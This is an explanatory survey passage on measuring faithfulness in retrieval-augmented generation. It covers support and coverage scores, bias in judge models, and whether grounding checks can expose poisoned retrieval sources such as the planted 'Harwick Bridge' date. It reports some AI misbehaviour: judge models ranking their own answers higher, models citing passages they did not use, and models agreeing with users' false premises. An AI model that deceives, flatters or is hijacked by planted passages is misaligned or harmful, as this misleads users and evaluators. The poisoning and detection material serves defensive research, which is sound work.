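Measuring the problem requires a list of everything a good answer should contain. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, built such lists from Formula 1 timing data. For each decision about race strategy, software worked out the relevant facts, such as when a driver stopped for tyres and whether the move gained a place. Models then explained the decision from the data. Santillana measured support, the share of the models' claims that the data supported, and coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the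 models stated correctly. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results for about 200 decisions explained in Portuguese.

| Model | Support | Coverage | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
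| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok 4.3 ranks first by support and last by the combined score. Its last place means little because five of the six models have very similar combined scores. Claude's result is clear, with the lowest support and by far the highest coverage. In English, Grok covered 84% of the relevant facts and ranked first by the combined score, so its answers are not always brief. The effect was milder for weather forecasts, perhaps because each forecast had fewer facts to leave out.

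Santillana then asked five models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, which is hard to explain. Santillana warns that failed calls to the model that extracts claims can count as zero coverage. Such failures had reversed a ranking until the test was rerun. The lists are also complete only for the types of fact that the software covers. One model named a driver and described an effect on the championship, neither of which was in its data, and still got a perfect support score because the software did not check such claims.

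Refusals are the extreme case. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in long texts based on Balzac's novels. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some had no answer in the text. They defined faithfulness as not making up an answer. With the context window full, adding an instruction not to make anything up had the following effect on GPT-5-mini.

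| Measure | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 73% | 90% |
| Stated facts found | 89% | 72% |
| Correct inferences | 88% | 68% |

The instruction was a success when judged by faithfulness alone, but it could make a model miss facts stated in the text. In one test, with the facts clustered near the middle of the text, GPT-5-mini scored 100% for faithfulness but found none of the stated facts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". The loss was smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose faithfulness rose from 84% to 87% while the share of stated facts it found fell from 99% to 97%.

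One remedy is to report coverage alongside support, as Santillana does and as Chaganti does for citations. Both methods need a list of the right facts or sources, which rarely exists for a company's own documents. FACTS Grounding needs no such list, because its judges check whether the reply answers the request before giving it any credit. In the benchmark's original version, this check moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

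However, the check is a weak safeguard. Jacovi and colleagues compared it with human verdicts on 450 replies, and the error rates suggest that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate ones. The original version rejected a reply only if every judge did, so it would have caught only the worst replies. A reply can also answer the request adequately but omit important facts.

### Different judges, different scores

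A score also depends on which model is the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, found a much stronger bias than the three-point self-preference among the original FACTS judges. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, by an average of 1.22 places, including those whose answers the panel ranked near the bottom.

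Evidence of self-preference is less clear in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a RAG assistant for university policies. GPT-5.4 judged seven models and ranked itself first. Two outside judges then scored the same answers. With GPT-5.4's own entry left out, the judges' rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, but the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out that GPT-5.4 had favored its own answers.

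*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found no sign of a judge favoring its own developer's models. A judge from the GPT-5.6 family checked whether answers included specific critical facts. It was stricter than a Qwen judge with every model, and the gap was widest for a model from its own developer. The result may differ from the medical study's because checking for a specific fact depends less on the judge's preferences than ranking whole answers does.

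Judges can disagree widely without any favouritism. With the best instructions that Jacovi and colleagues found for each judge, the three original FACTS judges passed between 32% and 56% of the replies that people had marked as not fully grounded. With other instructions, GPT-4o passed between 18% and 98% of those replies. The instructions that led it to pass 18% also led it to reject 39% of the grounded replies.

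Such differences can change a ranking. Tamber and colleagues ranked ten models by how many of their summaries people had marked as containing hallucinations. Vectara's public leaderboard, which relies on HHEM, reversed the order of 16 of the 45 pairs of models, and FaithJudge reversed six.

Averaging several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it can't remove errors that the judges share. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The five best judges agreed more with one another (0.46) than with people (0.28). That test covered general qualities such as naturalness and safety, so the figures may differ for grounding.

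In the FaithBench test, a majority vote among four judges had a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 84.0% for the best judge alone. The three weaker judges could outvote the best one. Tamber and colleagues found that a panel outperformed a single judge on some other datasets.

Malin and colleagues trained a model to weight scorers according to human ratings rather than equally. They combined judge models with simpler measures, such as the number of words an answer shares with the reference text. The table gives the correlation with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect.

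| Task | Best single measure | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about conversations | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries of conversations | 0.578 | 0.581 |

Only the gain for long answers is large, and the evidence for it is weak. Each task had 100 human-rated examples, and the researchers held some back to test the combined measure. Even with all 100, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.659 would run from about 0.53 to 0.76. The single measures seem to have been scored on the full set, so the two columns may not cover the same answers. The question-answering ratings relied on reference answers, not retrieved passages, so it is uncertain whether the same weights would improve a grounding score for RAG.

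## Can a grounding score reveal a poisoned source?

Even a perfectly accurate scorer could not reveal a poisoned source, because a grounding score depends only on the answer and the context. In one version of the Harwick Bridge case, the bridge opened in 1932 and an attacker planted the passage that gives 1938. In another, the bridge opened in 1938 and the same passage is genuine. If the model answers "1938" both times, the scorer receives the same text and must give the same score, 1.0.

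The score can even move in the wrong direction. With only the planted passage in the context, the false answer scores 1.0 and the true one scores zero. If the context also includes the clean passage, a scorer that accepts support from any one passage, as *MiniCheck* does, gives both dates a score of 1.0. Fabrications would lower the average score, but Lee and Kim's attacks mostly produced hijacks.

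A grounding score measures only whether the source supports the answer. Checking whether the model used the source, and whether the source is true, requires separate tests.

### Is the source true?

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a citation score responds to false sources. They study deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. For this experiment, they put together 15 pairs of claims by hand. Each pair had a true claim and a false claim, each with its own supporting web page. In one pair, the true claim was that modern cars using synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between oil changes, and the false claim was that drivers must change the oil every 3,000 miles.

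The researchers then assembled sets of 15 claims, replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones, and scored each set in two ways. The first score, taken from an existing benchmark called DeepResearch Bench, measured whether each cited page supports its claim. It stayed at about 100% even when all the claims were false. The second score, based on a check against outside evidence, fell almost in step as the share of false claims rose.

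The grounding score was almost certain to stay flat, since the researchers had chosen a supporting page for every false claim. The fall in the other score is more informative, because it shows that software can catch at least some false claims that have supporting citations. The outside check normally works as follows, although this experiment skipped the first step and supplied the claims directly.

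1. A language model picks out the 30 most important factual claims in a report.
2. For each claim, it writes neutral search queries. It would search for "current inflation rate", for example, and not for "inflation dropped to 2%", which might favour pages that agree with the claim.
3. It goes through the search results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it.
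4. A judge model labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

If *S*, *P* and *C* are the numbers of supported, partially supported and contradicted claims, the score is

factuality = (*S* + 0.5*P*) / (*S* + *P* + *C*)

The formula leaves out unverifiable claims, so a report with nine supported claims and one falsehood that no other page discusses would score 1.0. This gap is serious because planted passages tend to succeed most easily on obscure subjects.

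Each set has only 15 claims, so each claim moves the result by about seven percentage points. Many of the falsehoods were also famous, such as the claims that the Moon landings were staged and that people use only 10% of their brains, so many web pages rebut them. A more obscure falsehood, such as a wrong opening date for a minor bridge, would be a harder test because fewer pages would rebut it.

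The outside check is also a RAG system, and it retrieves from the open web, which an attacker may have poisoned. Ben Avraham and colleagues list retrieval bias among the method's limitations but do not discuss deliberate poisoning. When Lily Ray published an article about a Google search update she had invented, such a check might have found little besides her article and the AI summaries that repeated it.

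The same paper scored three open-source research agents, and the one with the highest citation score had the lowest factuality score. LangChain's agent, running on GPT-5, scored 15.9 out of 100 for citations and 44.6 for factuality. Smolagents' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8 and 58.2. The two scores can therefore rank systems in opposite orders, though three agents are too few to establish a pattern, and the low citation scores partly reflect claims with no citation.

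### Did the model use the source?

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite whichever passage agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation meets the first two conditions but not the third, so a check of support alone will pass it. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for a source afterwards.

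Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 Cohere model trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from Natural Questions with five passages in its context. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document without any supporting facts. They asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

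The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when that document was a random one. The rate rose to 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The researchers had altered the documents to invite a mistaken citation, so these percentages don't mean that more than half of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may also have taken its answer from the right passage and then cited both.

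Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model gave the new number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory. They discarded unclear cases.

The researchers tested six small open-weight models from 2024. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. One model dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the researchers had changed the date in the passages to 1952.

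Small details of the test had large effects on the rate. At first the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year from a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was also higher when the new date was less plausible. For Qwen2.5-14B it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the test partly measures resistance to false passages. It is in effect a poisoning experiment in which every passage that gives the date is poisoned.

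Abbas and colleagues also used four entailment models to try to detect which claims the language model had made from memory, but these did little better than guessing. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which the language model picks a citation that agrees with what it has already written, so the support is real. That explanation holds for ordinary passages, but the edited passages in this experiment no longer contained the dates that the language model gave from memory, so an accurate checker should have flagged those claims. Errors by the entailment models must therefore explain at least part of the poor result.

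### Removing the passage

Removing a passage and generating the answer again can also test whether the passage affected the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) records the model's answer with all the information present, then withholds one piece at a time and generates four new answers without it. If the model answers "1938" with the planted passage and "1932" all four times without it, the passage changed the answer.

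A finer version measures how much the answer's probability falls. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula. For an answer *Y*, a question *X* and a context *C*, the score of passage *c*ᵢ is

*s*ᵢ = log p(*Y* | *C*, *X*) − log p(*Y* | *C* without *c*ᵢ, *X*)

If the probability of "1938" is 0.80 with the planted passage and 0.08 without it, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A score near zero means that removing the passage barely changed the probability.

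A low score doesn't prove that the passage went unused. The model may have learned the date in training, in which case it will give the same answer without the passage, even if it did use it. *Did the Model Use That?* therefore counts information as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

Repetition causes a similar problem, which matters more for poisoning because attackers often plant several passages. Suppose five planted passages all give 1938. When the researcher removes any one of them, the other four still support the answer, so no single passage appears responsible. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends the formula to decide whether an answer came from the context or from memory. The extended formula attributes an answer to memory if no single removal lowers the answer's probability, so it would wrongly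 attribute 1938 to memory when it came from the planted passages.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect with honest repetition. Long reports often state a fact more than once. In one of their examples, a survey result of 92% appears in a chart, in the text beside it, and in both forms again 27 pages later. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they first hid the place that a benchmark had marked as the source, then every place they knew of that gave the fact. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly.

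| Model | Marked source hidden | All known copies hidden | Survived the first but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

The last column gives the share of answers that depended on the document even though removing one passage suggested they did not. The figures are rough because each row covers only 25 to 32 answers. The researchers also made sure that every input contained a copy. But the problem does not seem limited to weak models, because the four tested include GPT-6.1 Sol, from 2026, as well as three small models from 2025.

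The remedy is to remove all the passages that make the same claim. Dahal and Xiong could remove every planted passage because they had planted them themselves, but an operator has to find them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies, which closed 78% of the gap between hiding one copy and hiding all of them. An operator could also group passages by the date they give and remove one group at a time. Even after removing a whole group, the operator cannot tell which of its passages the model relied on.

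Probabilities don't fully solve the problem either. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of identifying claims that came from the model's memory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The best methods removed the whole context and looked only at the disputed number, and one of these scored between 0.70 and 0.88. But fewer than half of the claims it flagged came from memory, because it also flags numbers that the model could have recalled but took from the documents. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested numbers without any documents, yet it gave the edited passage's number for 191 of them.

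### Tracing influential words

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the words in a passage that most strongly affect the model. Their method, TRACE, runs before the model answers and needs no advance knowledge of the target answer. It calculates how much each token affects the probability that the model will write a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". If *x*ᵢ is the vector for a token and *y* is the phrase, then

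influence(*x*ᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(*y* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)‖

A high value means that a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE selects the most influential tokens in each passage, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase is influential in several passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that word or phrase in place of the fixed one. It raises an alert if influential words recur across passages again. For the Harwick Bridge, "1938" might be influential in four of five passages.

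Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question. At a balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned contexts and 13% of clean ones on three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. It also identified at least part of the target answer in 81% of attacks. If one context in 100 were poisoned, only about 6% of alerts would be correct. Chen and colleagues recommend the method only as a first screening step.

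TRACE can also raise an alert when accurate passages agree. Tests on 17 questions used clean contexts in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alert in 39% of these tests. It can detect that several passages are pushing the model towards one answer, but not whether that answer is correct. It is also not designed to catch a single planted passage. Removing passages one at a time works best when no other passage repeats the claim, so the two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses.

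### Labelling each claim twice

A geography benchmark scores a claim's source and its correctness separately. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a short brief of statistics about the area around a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi and asked three questions about each point. A judge model, Claude Fable 5.1, then split the answers into claims and gave each claim one of four labels. The examples below come from an invented answer about Paris.

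| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **From the brief** | "8,440 residents", as in the brief | "Over 90 restaurants", when the brief lists 79 |
| **From outside the brief** | The area is part of the Marais, which the brief does not mention | "Three metro stations", when the brief has nothing on transport |

The judge agreed with a human annotator on 85% of 2,203 claims. Perez tested 16 configurations of small open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, with ten runs for each city.

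The last question about each city contained a false premise. In Chicago, the user praised the easy walk to supermarkets, although the brief listed none. Llama 3.1 8B had already reported twice that there were no supermarkets, but it accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. In Hanoi, the user asserted that hardly anyone lived in the area, and most models agreed. They usually defended the claim by misreading the brief's own population figures, so the judge labelled the errors as coming from the brief. The hallucination rate for Hanoi stayed near zero and would not have revealed the failure on its own.

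These labels would not expose a poisoned source, because Perez treats the brief as true even when it contradicts outside knowledge. They also record only whether a claim could have come from the brief, not whether the model used the brief. To adapt the benchmark to poisoning, a researcher would have to check the brief independently and test whether the model used it.

### Four measurements of one answer

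The table combines these four measurements for the Harwick Bridge, assuming that all are free of errors. In every row except the seventh, the context contains the clean passage (1932), the planted passage (1938) and a third passage with a misprint (1923). In the seventh row, it contains only the planted passage. The removal test removes every passage that gives the same date as the answer.

| Answer | Counts towards ASR? | Grounding score | Outside fact check | Removal test |
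|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932", only because of the clean passage | No | 1 | True | Answer changes |
| "1932", with or without the clean passage | No | 1 | True | Answer stays |
| "1938", only because of the planted passage | Yes | 1 | False | Answer changes |
| "1938", with or without the planted passage | Yes | 1 | False | Answer stays |
| "1923", only because of the misprint | No | 1 | False | Answer changes |
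| "1941", which no passage gives | No | 0 | False | Nothing to remove |
| "1932", with only the planted passage in the context | No | 0 | True | Nothing to remove |
| "The sources disagree" | No | No date to score | No date to check | No date to test |

The grounding score is 1 for the first five answers, three of which are false. Every case can be distinguished from the others only by using all four measurements. Without the attack success rate (ASR), the planted falsehood in the third row looks the same as the misprint in the fifth. Without the fact check, the misprint looks the same as the correct answer in the first row. Only the removal test shows whether a passage caused an answer or just agreed with it, and that test depends on the grounding check to identify the passages to remove.

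Outside an experiment, only the attacker knows the target answer, so an operator cannot calculate the ASR. The operator can still use the other three measurements to find answers that are supported but false, and the removal test to check whether a source is responsible. These methods can't distinguish an attack from a misprint, but the operator needs to correct the source in either case.

The outside check is the weak point because it may find a copy of the planted passage on the web and accept it. The third row would then change from "False" to "True", and an operator without the ASR could not tell the hijacked answer "1938" from the correct answer in the first row.
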